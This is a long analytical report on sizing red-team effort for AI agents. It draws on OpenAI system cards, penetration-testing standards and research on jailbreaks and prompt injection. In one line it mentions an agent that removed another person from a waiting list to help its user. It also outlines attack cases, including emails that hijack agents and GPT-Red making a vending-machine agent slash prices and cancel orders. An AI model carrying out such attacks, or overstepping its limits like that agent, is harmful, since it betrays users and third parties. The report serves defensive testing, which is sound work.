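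OpenAI evidently didn't require that experts stop finding universal jailbreaks before release. It argued that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of steps, and that its safeguards create obstacles at many of them. If so, it would be more useful to measure how far a jailbroken model gets through a whole attack before someone stops it. The institute's results are worrying here too, because some of its jailbreaks worked on long tasks and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

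OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out eight weeks later. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The card estimates 200,000 GPU-hours for automated red teaming, more than 70% below the figure for the earlier, less dangerous model. The actual effort may have risen or fallen, because the estimate covers only one portion of the work and counts only the computing used to run Astra, not the models that attacked it. OpenAI also says that newer attackers, such as its automated red teamer GPT-Red, get more from the same amount of computing.

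The findings are also hard to compare, because OpenAI judged jailbreaks differently for GPT-5.6 and Astra. For GPT-5.6, a universal jailbreak had to produce forbidden output on multiple examples. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked, then whether the model remained capable while jailbroken. Four private organisations tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, while OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI then took steps to block them.

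Calendar time may be the tightest limit. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its testers received access to the next version on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. In that time they found that an early variant, with the outer layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests in one test of biological misuse. OpenAI sent an updated variant, which refused every request when tested again. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. If the final report had described a more serious problem, OpenAI would have had four days to deal with it or postpone the launch.

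### Prompt injection and Dots

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix for Dots, its always-on personal agents, to the Astra card. Each agent has its own cloud computer and browser, works through connected accounts and can start tasks without a new request from the user. OpenAI did extra red teaming because such an agent is more likely to encounter new emails and other untrusted content. That reason is close to the idea of exposure, although OpenAI doesn't estimate how many attacks a user's agent will encounter.

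There were two kinds of automated test. In the first, each of 100 simulated agents received 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks written by a version of GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the second, the attacker kept rewriting a single email in response to what the agent did. It ran 100 such campaigns, and none of its 2,638 valid attempts succeeded.

These numbers are large for a red-teaming exercise but less so for a deployment. The agent service in the earlier worked example, which receives 500 planted instructions a day, would receive 16,600 in about a month. The test emails also came from one automated attacker, so they were probably less varied than emails from thousands of strangers would be.

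Human testers then attacked the agents in email, calendar, shopping and business tasks, using realistic workspaces filled with invented data. They found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and in when the agents asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and retested selected scenarios. In those scenarios, the changes reduced the problem even when the user had told the agent never to ask permission. OpenAI does not report how many testers took part or how long they spent.

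OpenAI now gives a reason for releasing the product with some known prompt injection vulnerabilities remaining. It argues that release was appropriate because attacks typically took a lot of preparation, required either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

The argument would be stronger with figures for how long the setup took and how often attempts at reproduction failed. "Significant setup" could mean an hour or a month, and an attack that works one time in 20 is hard to reproduce in a test but still useful to someone who can send 1,000 emails. Permissive instructions may also be common, since experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent often let it run with full automatic approval. Still, outsiders can examine and dispute this argument, which they couldn't do for ChatGPT agent.

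### The figures side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the card's sections on red teaming and safeguards do not give the information.

| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Dots, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-hours attacking safeguards | 40 (FAR.AI only); none stated for prompt injection | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
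| Automated effort | Not stated | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | 200,000 GPU-hours for one portion | 16,600 attack emails; 2,638 attempts at refining one |
| Outside testers | 16 individuals, FAR.AI, UK AISI, CAISI and several unnamed organisations | Four private organisations and UK AISI | Four private organisations and SecureBio | Number not stated |
| Expertise | Biosafety, jailbreaks, cybersecurity | Jailbreaks, including biological and cyber misuse | Jailbreaks, biosecurity | Red teamers who knew OpenAI's systems well |
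| Access | Pre-release product; UK AISI also saw the monitor's reasoning | Monitor's reasoning and live filter results | Feedback on which safeguard blocked an attack | Realistic workspaces with invented data |
| Entry points | User's requests; webpages | User's requests; connected apps, search and other tools | User's requests; coding, tools and computer use | Email, calendar, shopping and business tasks |
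| Findings | 16 submissions above threshold, 3 partial weaknesses, 7 universal attacks; not stated for prompt injection | Universal jailbreaks in every UK AISI round | None that qualified from the four organisations; some from OpenAI's own search | No automated success; weaknesses in disclosure and confirmation |
| Fixes before release | All seven universal attacks patched | Reported jailbreaks addressed; UK AISI expected more | New jailbreaks addressed | Better results in retested scenarios; some known flaws remained |
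| Users reached | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The entry points in the middle two columns represent less testing effort than they appear to. For GPT-5.6 and Astra, human testers concentrated on jailbreaks, while the results for connected apps and other tools come from automated attacks or fixed sets of earlier ones. One of these sets, from Gray Swan, contained 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. This is a big improvement, but it measures the agent's resistance, not the effort spent finding new attacks.

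Other laboratories' figures would be hard to fit into the same rows. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 counts attempts per scenario, which readers can't convert into hours without knowing how long an attempt takes and how much the attacker learns from each failure. OpenAI collected comments from nearly 200 early-access partners for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This feedback is easy to mistake for red teaming. It may reveal ordinary mistakes, but it is different from having 200 teams try to break the model.

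OpenAI could fill many of these gaps by publishing the total hours, the number of testers, and whether anyone had attacked the final version after the last fixes. Attackers would probably gain nothing from this information. A breakdown of hours by entry point might reveal which ones OpenAI had neglected, so there is a case for showing that only to government testers or an outside assessor.

### Hours per million users

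Dividing the hours by the number of users could help compare products of different sizes. The ChatGPT agent card doesn't give a user number, and VentureBeat reports only that paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the agent. The calculation below therefore assumes three possible user numbers.

| Assumed users | Using FAR.AI's 40 hours | Using the 5,000 hours on biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
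| 1 million | 40 hours per million | 5,000 hours per million |
| 10 million | 4 | 500 |
| 100 million | 0.4 | 50 |

The ratio of hours to users changes by a factor of 125 depending on which count of hours is used. That is more than the hundredfold difference between a product with 1 million users and one with 100 million. It is also unclear how many users to divide the 5,000 hours by, since those hours also covered GPT-5, which had its own users. The ratio can't be calculated for prompt injection.

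Even with better data, red-teaming hours per user would be a poor measure of whether an agent had been tested enough. If the number of users grows tenfold after release, hours per user fall by 90%, although the agent is no easier to attack. The work needed to find a flaw depends on the agent and on the testers' skill and access. When one tester finds a universal jailbreak and the developer fixes it, the fix protects every user, whether there are a thousand or a hundred million.

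The ratio also leaves out what users let the agent do. In the earlier comparison, the meeting summariser and the email agent each had 200 hours of testing, but the summariser had 50 users and the email agent had a million. That is four hours per user for the summariser and less than a second for the email agent. If both had a million users, the ratios would be equal, but the email agent would still need far more testing.

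With more users, a missed flaw does more harm, and more people may look for one. A developer can estimate the second effect directly. Suppose an agent has 10 million users and 1 in 100,000 makes a serious attempt at a jailbreak. If each of those 100 attackers spends 50 hours, they will spend 5,000 hours in total, as much as OpenAI reports for its three biological campaigns. With 100 million users, the total would be 50,000 hours.

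An attacker usually achieves less in an hour than a tester does, because attackers repeat one another's work and can't see the monitor's reasoning, and some will be banned before they get far. But attackers can continue for as long as the product is on sale. Comparing testers' hours with attackers' hours is rough, but it at least measures the testing against a threat to the product. The comparison works less well for prompt injection, where the attackers may not be users.

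### Users, capability or the calendar

OpenAI's effort seems to depend more on what a model can do than on how many people will use it. The clearest case is Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI doesn't cite the expected number of users as a reason.

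The amount of red teaming appears to depend on which capability thresholds a model reaches. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology, and the detailed campaigns covered biological misuse. The model was below High for cybersecurity, and cyber misuse was not among the two risks that OpenAI's human red teamers covered. A year later GPT-5.6 was High for cybersecurity, and jailbreaks for cyber misuse became a main target. A weakness of this approach is that two models with nearly the same ability can receive very different amounts of testing if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. OpenAI recognised this with ChatGPT agent, which had improved only slightly on models already close to the High threshold, and chose the stricter treatment because small improvements add up.

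The size and kind of deployment also had some influence. OpenAI mentions broader user reach and terminal access as reasons for adding safeguards to ChatGPT agent, and it gave Dots extra red teaming because they read more untrusted content. It doesn't explain in either case how much more testing the extra exposure required.

The release schedule may matter as much as either. GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, 2026, GPT-5.6 followed 77 days later, and Astra 56 days after that. An outside team can't spend three months testing a model that the developer plans to release in two months. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by testing continuously. It describes its 2025 work with UK AISI as an ongoing collaboration not tied to one launch, and the attacks found on an older model helped protect ChatGPT agent.

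That continuity is good for safety, but it means the hours reported for each release depend partly on how a developer divides ongoing work between releases. The private testers of GPT-5.6 had worked on many earlier launches and already knew OpenAI's policies and safeguards, so they probably achieved more in a month than newcomers would have. A smaller developer that also spent a month on testing, but without years of earlier work behind it, would get much less from it.

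## How penetration tests are sized

Penetration testing is an obvious place to look for a rule about how much testing is enough, because companies have bought these tests for decades. The industry has many rules, some of them legally binding, but most specify who should test, what they should attack and how often. Few set a minimum length for a test, and the clearest example applies only to large financial firms.

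### From a list of systems to a number of days

The US standards agency NIST describes the usual procedure in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). The client first ranks its systems by how much harm a break-in would do, and generally tests the high-impact ones first. It then estimates the work from the number of components, how much they differ and which techniques the testers will use. A varied network takes more effort because it requires more kinds of expertise. If thousands of machines have the same set-up, testers can learn nearly as much from scanning a small sample as from scanning them all.

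If the work would cost more than the client's budget, the guide suggests finding more money or considering a smaller scope. Because the budget helps determine the scope, finishing a test on time and within budget doesn't show that the test was big enough.

Before testing begins, the client and the testers agree on a document called the rules of engagement. It names the testers, lists the systems they may attack, and gives them permission to do things that company policy normally forbids. It also covers what happens if they break something or discover a real intruder. Some systems may be off limits, such as a payroll database that the client considers too important to risk. Real attackers won't respect that exclusion, so anyone reading the results needs to know about it.

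Clients commonly buy a fixed number of tester-days, meaning days of work by one tester. The NIST guide doesn't recommend a number. It mentions a one-month test, but only to illustrate how often to hold status meetings. Testing firms advertise typical lengths, but they earn more from longer tests.

At the end, the testers write a report that lists the flaws they found, rates the risk and recommends fixes. It doesn't certify that there are no other flaws. Scarfone and colleagues call an assessment a snapshot of security and note that testers often have to work within a set period, while real attackers don't. Once the client has fixed the flaws, testers can check the fixes by repeating the original test exactly.

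A checklist can also set the depth of a test. The Application Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has three levels of requirements, with higher levels for applications that need more protection. Unlike a set number of days, a checklist gives testers a clear finishing point. But like a benchmark, it covers only the weaknesses its writers thought of.

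### Testing again after a change

Firms that handle payment card data must follow an industry standard called PCI DSS. It requires penetration tests from outside the network at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change, according to the text reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*. The tester can be an employee, but must be qualified and organisationally independent. According to Security Arsenal's *PCI DSS penetration testing requirements (Requirement 11.4)*, the same timetable applies to tests from inside the network, and firms must repeat a test to verify that a fix worked.

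Some controls need more frequent checks. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* explains that a service provider that isolates card data from its other networks must test that isolation every six months and after any change to it. None of these requirements specifies how many hours of testing to do.

For an AI agent, the rule about changes would matter much more than the yearly minimum. An agent that switched to each new OpenAI model would need five or six tests a year at the recent pace of releases. Some product changes should trigger a test even if the model stays the same. For example, letting an agent send email when it could previously only read it may add more risk than switching to a new model.

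### Twelve weeks for a bank

The longest official minimum comes from finance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets detailed rules for "threat-led" tests under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. The rules follow TIBER-EU, an earlier European framework. In a threat-led test, the red team imitates the attackers most likely to target the firm and tries to reach agreed objectives in its live systems. Most of the firm's staff, including those who defend its networks, don't know the test is happening.

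Size partly determines which firms must do this test. A payment company must do it if it handled more than €150 billion in transactions in each of the previous two years, although the authorities can exempt it if they judge its risks don't justify the test. The firm then chooses which of its functions to include, considering how much damage a failure would do to the financial system and how easily another firm could take over the function.

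Specialists spend about four weeks studying the firm and its likely attackers, and the firm selects at least three attack scenarios. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, and longer if the scope or complexity warrants it. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two or more testers with at least two years each. If three people worked full time for 12 weeks, they would put in 180 tester-days, or 1,440 hours, which is 36 times as long as FAR.AI spent attacking ChatGPT agent's safeguards. The regulation doesn't require full-time work, so some teams may spend less.

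The Commission based the 12 weeks on experience with TIBER-EU, to give testers time to carry out every stage of a realistic attack. It did not derive the number from an acceptable rate of break-ins. Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as information or access they need to reach the next stage, which partly makes up for real attackers having more time. Access to the safety monitor's reasoning probably helped UK AISI's testers in a similar way.

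The red team reports within four weeks of the attack ending, then reviews the attack with the defenders. The firm must explain the root cause of every finding and plan a fix. The authorities can then issue an attestation that the firm met the testing requirements. A firm could presumably receive one even if the red team had reached every objective.

### Official times for testing AI models

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also suggests a minimum time for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI). The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to give evaluators enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. The right period depends on the risk and on how new the method is, but the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods.

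The Code is less specific about staffing, which need only be "adequate", though it suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Two evaluators working full time for 20 business days would provide 40 tester-days, less than a quarter of the total for the three-person bank team.

Developers must also use external evaluators who are financially independent of them and free to reach their own conclusions. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. This second 20-day period is for recruitment and doesn't determine how long the tests last.

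The Code will apply to few agent developers. The experts who led the drafting expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. It covers developers of models, not companies that build an agent on someone else's model. It also requires every signatory to consider four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An agent that leaks a user's email wouldn't normally fall under any of them.

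The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2026) called for a voluntary framework for government testing. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers would give the government access to certain models for a maximum of 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A classified test of cyber capabilities would determine which models qualify. The order doesn't create a licensing requirement.

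The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it requires any particular amount of testing within the 30 days.

| | Official time | Kind of limit | Who tests |
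|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | None; repeat yearly and after significant changes | No limit on length | Qualified and organisationally independent testers |
| EU threat-led tests | 12 weeks of active attack | Minimum | If external, a manager and at least two testers |
| EU Code of Practice | 20 business days | Example of a suitable minimum | Qualified internal teams and, with exceptions, independent evaluators |
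| US executive order | 30 days | Maximum | The government |

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the EU and US periods are almost the same length. But an evaluator can cite the EU figure when asking for more time, while a US developer could give the government only a week and stay within the limit.

Recent testing periods have been both longer and shorter than 20 business days. The private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 had access for about five weeks before its release. SecureBio had at most 15 business days between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. A shorter period may be reasonable for a team that has already built its tests for an earlier version, since the Code takes into account how new a method is. A shorter period would be hard to justify for a team seeing a product for the first time.

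### What developers can borrow

Ranking targets by the harm they could cause works as well for agents as for banks. Under the EU Code, the more a developer relies on a safeguard when it judges a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it should test that safeguard under attack. A filter needs little testing if the company would be comfortable releasing its agent without it, but should get a large share of the testing days if nothing else stops the agent from leaking private files.

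Independence matters for red teaming agents too, because a team with a launch date to meet has a reason to stop early. The standards differ in how much they require. PCI DSS accepts a tester employed in a separate part of the organisation. DORA allows internal testers but requires a firm to bring in external ones every three tests. The EU Code rules out financial dependence, which could exclude a testing company that earns most of its income from one laboratory. DORA's mix of internal and external testers seems the most practical for a developer that tests continuously, since its own staff can do the routine work while outsiders periodically check for anything they missed.

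The developer can also adopt the rule about retesting after changes, with almost no alteration. It would have to define a significant change in advance, because product teams will otherwise be tempted to call their own changes minor. A reasonable definition would include a new model, a new tool or source of untrusted content, wider permissions, and weaker confirmation rules.

### Where agents differ from ordinary software

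Penetration testers can often prove a flaw with one successful attack, because ordinary software usually does the same thing when it receives the same input. An agent, however, may resist the same attack 19 times out of 20. If a developer tries to fix that weakness and the tester repeats the attack once, the agent has a 95% chance of passing even if the fix did nothing. The tester would have to require 59 passes in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

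The difference between predictable software and unpredictable agents is easy to exaggerate. Some ordinary software flaws appear only when two events happen at exactly the right moment, and penetration testers also send fake emails to employees, whose reactions are hard to predict. An agent that reads a hostile email is in some ways more like an employee than a server. One employee ignoring one email doesn't show that a company has fixed phishing, so companies train staff and also limit what a single deceived person can do.

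Fixes are also less reliable for AI agents than for ordinary software. When a programmer adds a missing check, the original attack normally stops working for good, so repeating the exact test is a sensible way to confirm the fix. With an agent, the same retest may show only that it now recognises one wording. UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's patches. A retest of an agent therefore needs time to try new variations as well as the original attack.

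But an agent also contains a lot of ordinary software, where the usual rules still apply. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent after release in only one business day. Removing a permission is even more dependable, because no prompt can make an agent send email or post online if it has no way to do so.

Finally, security teams have a shared way to rate ordinary flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, and a US government database publishes scores for known flaws. These scores help a client decide which repairs are urgent. Attacks on agents have no equally settled scale. OpenAI's criteria for jailbreaks changed between GPT-5.6 and Astra, and the severity of a prompt injection depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Without an agreed scale, a developer and its testers can disagree about whether the product is ready even when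 they accept all the same findings.

### Sizing an email agent

Suppose the agent with a million users from the earlier exposure example can read webpages, manage a calendar, and read, send and delete email. A penetration tester would count four ways for outsiders to reach it (emails, attachments, calendar invitations and webpages) and three worst outcomes (leaking private data, sending messages as the user and deleting things permanently), which makes 12 combinations. The numbers of days below are assumptions, since the standards don't supply them.

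| Work | Tester-days |
|---|---|
| Mapping the agent's tools and agreeing the rules of engagement | 4 |
| Attacking the ordinary software, such as accounts and connections | 10 |
| Prompt injection: 12 combinations at two days each | 24 |
| Writing the report | 4 |
| Retesting after fixes | 6 |
| Total | 48 |

Two testers could finish in 24 working days, slightly longer than the EU Code's example. Repeating everything for six new models a year would take 288 tester-days, so the developer would probably automate some of it or retest only what had changed. The estimate leaves out jailbreaks by the user, which would need testers with different expertise.

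After the 48 days, the developer could justifiably say that skilled people had spent two days on each of 12 routes to serious harm, and that it had dealt with what they found. For the ordinary software, this is about as much assurance as a bank or shop gets from a routine penetration test. It would be a respectable effort for a first release to a few thousand users.

A test of this size would not show that the agent meets a target failure rate. In the earlier example, private data thefts stay at about one a year only if no more than 1 in 1,825 attempts succeeds. Four of the 12 combinations involve private data, so they get eight days of testing, or 320 attempts if a tester makes 40 a day. An agent that failed ten times as often as the target allows would still have a 17% chance of passing all 320, assuming that each attempt was independent and as likely to succeed as a real attack.

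The 48-day estimate would also be the same for ten users or ten million. Penetration testers can sample identical machines because a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them, and by that logic a million copies of an agent count as one target. That makes sense for finding flaws, but each extra user also brings more hostile emails and webpages, which the estimate doesn't account for.

The EU Code's security rules define an outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who work on an operation for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. Three months of full-time work by ten people is about 650 person-days, more than 13 times the effort in the table. Most people who send hostile emails won't put in nearly that much effort, but a group that expected to reach a million inboxes with one working attack might.

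## Dividing the hours among testers and targets

Suppose the developer of the email agent has 500 hours for testing, roughly six weeks' work for two people. It has to choose who will do the testing and which parts of the product they will attack. It also needs a way to tell whether a long list of successful attacks exposes many different weaknesses or repeatedly exploits the same one.

### People and programs

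*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed attacks, adaptive programs and people. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after trying a fixed set of known attacks or a generic automated attacker with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues tuned their programs to each defence and ran them with plenty of computing power.

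| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive programs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that look for attacks | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, and people beat every challenge. In 29 scenarios, the competitors and one of the programs attacked the same defended agents. At least one person succeeded in every scenario. The program, which used a language model to keep rewriting its most promising attempts, succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 attempts at each.

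This comparison favours people, because it is between a crowd and a single run of the program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. A developer that hires one specialist may therefore get someone who does worse than the program. The program might also have done better with several fresh starts, since its results varied a lot from run to run and it usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 attempts. Four runs of 200 attempts may work better than one run of 800.

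Within a year OpenAI reported the opposite result in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company trained its automated red teamer. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and had the attacker play against a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, and a defender earned one for resisting and still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. The training used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

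OpenAI then gave GPT-Red scenarios from an earlier public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). It also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for the same price, and cancelling another customer's order.

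The gap between 84% and 13% probably overstates the difference in skill. Wallace and colleagues describe these scores as averages, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone in the crowd broke it. Practice also explains part of the gap. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it first, and much better when it could practise on the target. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

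GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. Its prompt injection training let it change only one tool result or a few unprotected files in each task, so it got little training in coordinating several planted documents.

Using the same attacker for training and testing is also a problem. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the largest GPT-5.6 model then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in the competition scenarios, which used indirect injections. But on the hardest sets of attacks and tasks OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted only between about half and 89% of attacks. Some of those failures may be grading errors or ambiguous cases. Even so, the 0.05% failure rate is better evidence of how well GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red than of how it would do against a new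 attacker.

OpenAI's tests of Dots are a good reason to use both human testers and automated attacks, since the human testers found weaknesses after every automated attack had failed.

### What each kind of tester contributes

Ideally, a table would give findings per hour or per dollar for each type of tester, but few organisations publish the figures needed to calculate them. The best available results are for different targets.

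| Testers | Target | Result | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, jailbreak specialists | ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards | 3 partial weaknesses | 40 hours |
| 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety | ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded risk thresholds | Not stated |
| CAISI, with early access | ChatGPT agent's ordinary software and the agent itself | 2 serious flaws | Not stated |
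| UK AISI, with inside information | GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Often within hours |
| Competition entrants | 29 defended agent scenarios | All 29 broken | Over 500 people and $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges |
| Search program | The same 29 scenarios | 69% broken | Up to 800 attempts each |
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.1 in competition scenarios | 84% broken | Not stated |

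FAR.AI found one partial weakness every 13 hours on average. The competition cost $500 in prizes per challenge, which is cheap because most entrants win nothing. If 500 people spent just two hours each, the prizes bought 1,000 hours at $20 an hour. GPT-Red was expensive to train, but each further attack costs little, so it suits a developer that will test many products and versions. OpenAI does not make it available to other developers.

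Smaller developers have cheaper options. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to attack agents, first by copying successful reasoning from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and then by practising. This doubled the small model's success rate, raising it above DeepSeek-R1's.

Domain experts are worth their higher cost when only they can recognise a dangerous answer. A security specialist may get an agent to describe a laboratory procedure without knowing whether the procedure would work. For an email agent, the experts might be fraud investigators, who know what a criminal would do with access to someone's inbox. Domain experts do not need to be good at writing attacks if someone else on the team is.

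Novices are much less likely to find a difficult flaw, but they help to show what an ordinary attacker could do. Success rates per submission in the competition ranged from close to zero to 44%, depending on the model, task and defence. With one defence on GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked. Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced entrants and people who submit many attacks with a script can lower such averages. The averages are therefore informative about casual attackers but a poor guide to harm that a single expert could cause, especially if the expert then shares the attack.

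Success rates from competitions are also unreliable for judging a defence. On several models, entrants succeeded more often with a defence than without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 29% without a defence and 44% with spotlighting, which marks text to help a model keep its instructions separate from other content. The defence may not have weakened the agent, since different people may have entered the two challenges, or entrants may have used what they learned in one in the other.

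### Independence and access

Outside testers have less reason than employees to stop early, but they may waste days learning what an employee could have explained in an hour.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to know the design of one defence, MELON, which runs the agent a second time to check whether outside content is controlling its actions. Their attack program broke MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with a full description. Hiding the design had therefore blocked about a fifth of the attacks. A developer shouldn't count on that protection when deciding whether to release, because it would disappear if the design leaked.

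The same paper also supports using independent testers. The people who built the defences mostly reported near-zero attack success rates, but other researchers then broke those defences. Some of that difference comes from stronger methods, and the outsiders also knew how the defences worked. But a team that has spent months building a defence is a poor judge of whether someone has tried hard enough to break it.

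Developers can give independent testers inside access. The testers should choose their own targets, see the design of the safeguards, and be free to report what they find. CAISI's work on ChatGPT agent came close to this, and its testers found flaws that OpenAI's earlier effort had missed. OpenAI called the collaboration a preliminary step into a new area of red teaming. The developer can also have a second group attack without inside information and compare the times to estimate how much longer a real attacker would need.

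### A grid for the email agent

A coverage grid for the email agent can start with the four entry points for outsiders (such as emails and webpages) and the three harms (such as leaking private data) from the earlier estimate. A full grid also needs the user's own request as an entry point and deliberate misuse by the user, such as fraud, as a harm.

With five entry points, four harms and three kinds of attacker, the grid has 60 cells. Many of them make no sense, because a stranger can't type into the user's request box and users have no reason to steal their own email. Removing these leaves 29.

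| Attacker | Entry points | Harms | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants instructions and waits for any agent | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Targets a chosen victim repeatedly | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| The user, attempting a jailbreak | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | | 29 |

Cells can still be too broad if they combine different outcomes, such as leaking a password and leaking a social security number. Zhou and colleagues separate such outcomes and also vary the series of tools the agent uses to reach them. Their method covered about 2.5 times as many outcomes and twice as many tool sequences as simpler ways of generating tests.

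Testers can check the grid against a published list of risks, such as the Top 10 for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025), which hundreds of experts drew up. It includes hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing its identity and privileges. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes three more entries: unexpected code execution, rogue agents, and attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent to get them to approve something harmful. The last of these is missing from the 29 cells. To cover it, testers would have to check what the agent tells the user before asking for confirmation, as well as what it does afterwards.

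TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the OWASP list draws on real incidents. This gives the list a practical basis but also biases it towards things that have already gone wrong. It doesn't specify how much testing each risk needs, so a team could check off all ten in a day.

Three kinds of failure need more attention than a checklist of this kind gives them.

- Long tasks. An agent may behave well for ten steps and fail on the two-hundredth. If each attempt takes a tester an hour to set up and review, 17 hours in a cell buys only 17 attempts.
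- Several agents together. OWASP does recognise this risk, including agents that collude and errors that spread from one agent to another. The difficulty is the number of tests. Three agents that can all message each other have six one-way connections, while ten agents have 90.
- Failures without an attacker. Most of the entries concern an attack, but the gym assistant that removed another member from a waiting list was only trying to help its user. Testers need to give the agent ordinary tasks with obstacles in the way and see what it does to get round them.

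Adding three cells for harms without an attacker brings the grid to 32. Testing every cell on both short and long tasks doubles that to 64, and testing with confirmation prompts both on and off doubles it again to 128. The 500 hours would then allow less than four hours per cell. No realistic budget can cover every combination in depth, so the developer has to decide what to test lightly.

### Spreading the hours or concentrating them

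Take the simpler grid of 29 cells, and suppose that each contains one flaw which takes an average of 20 hours to find. If testers are equally likely to find it in any hour, the chance that they find it within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/20)

The table compares three ways to spend the 500 hours. It also includes a better-protected agent, whose flaws take an average of 200 hours to find.

| Plan | Hours per cell | Chance of finding a 20-hour flaw | Chance of finding a 200-hour flaw |
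|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 17 in all 29 | 58% in every cell | 8% in every cell |
| Data theft only | 62.5 in 8 cells; none in the other 21 | 96% in 8 cells | 27% in 8 cells |
| Scout, then follow up | 55 in 6 cells; 5 in the other 23; 55 hours kept for retests | 94% in 6 cells; 22% in the others | 24% in 6 cells; 2% in the others |

For the weaker agent, the even plan would find about 17 flaws and the data-theft plan about eight. The data-theft plan is better only if finding a flaw that leaks private data is worth at least four times as much as finding any other flaw. For the stronger agent, finding such a flaw needs to be worth only about 1.2 times as much. A broad search therefore suits an agent with many easy flaws, while a concentrated search usually suits one that has already survived a lot of testing.

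The cells aren't really independent, because they all run on the same model. An attack that works through an email may well work through a calendar invitation, so testers should try every successful attack in the neighbouring cells before moving on. This takes minutes and makes scouting more valuable than it appears from the table.

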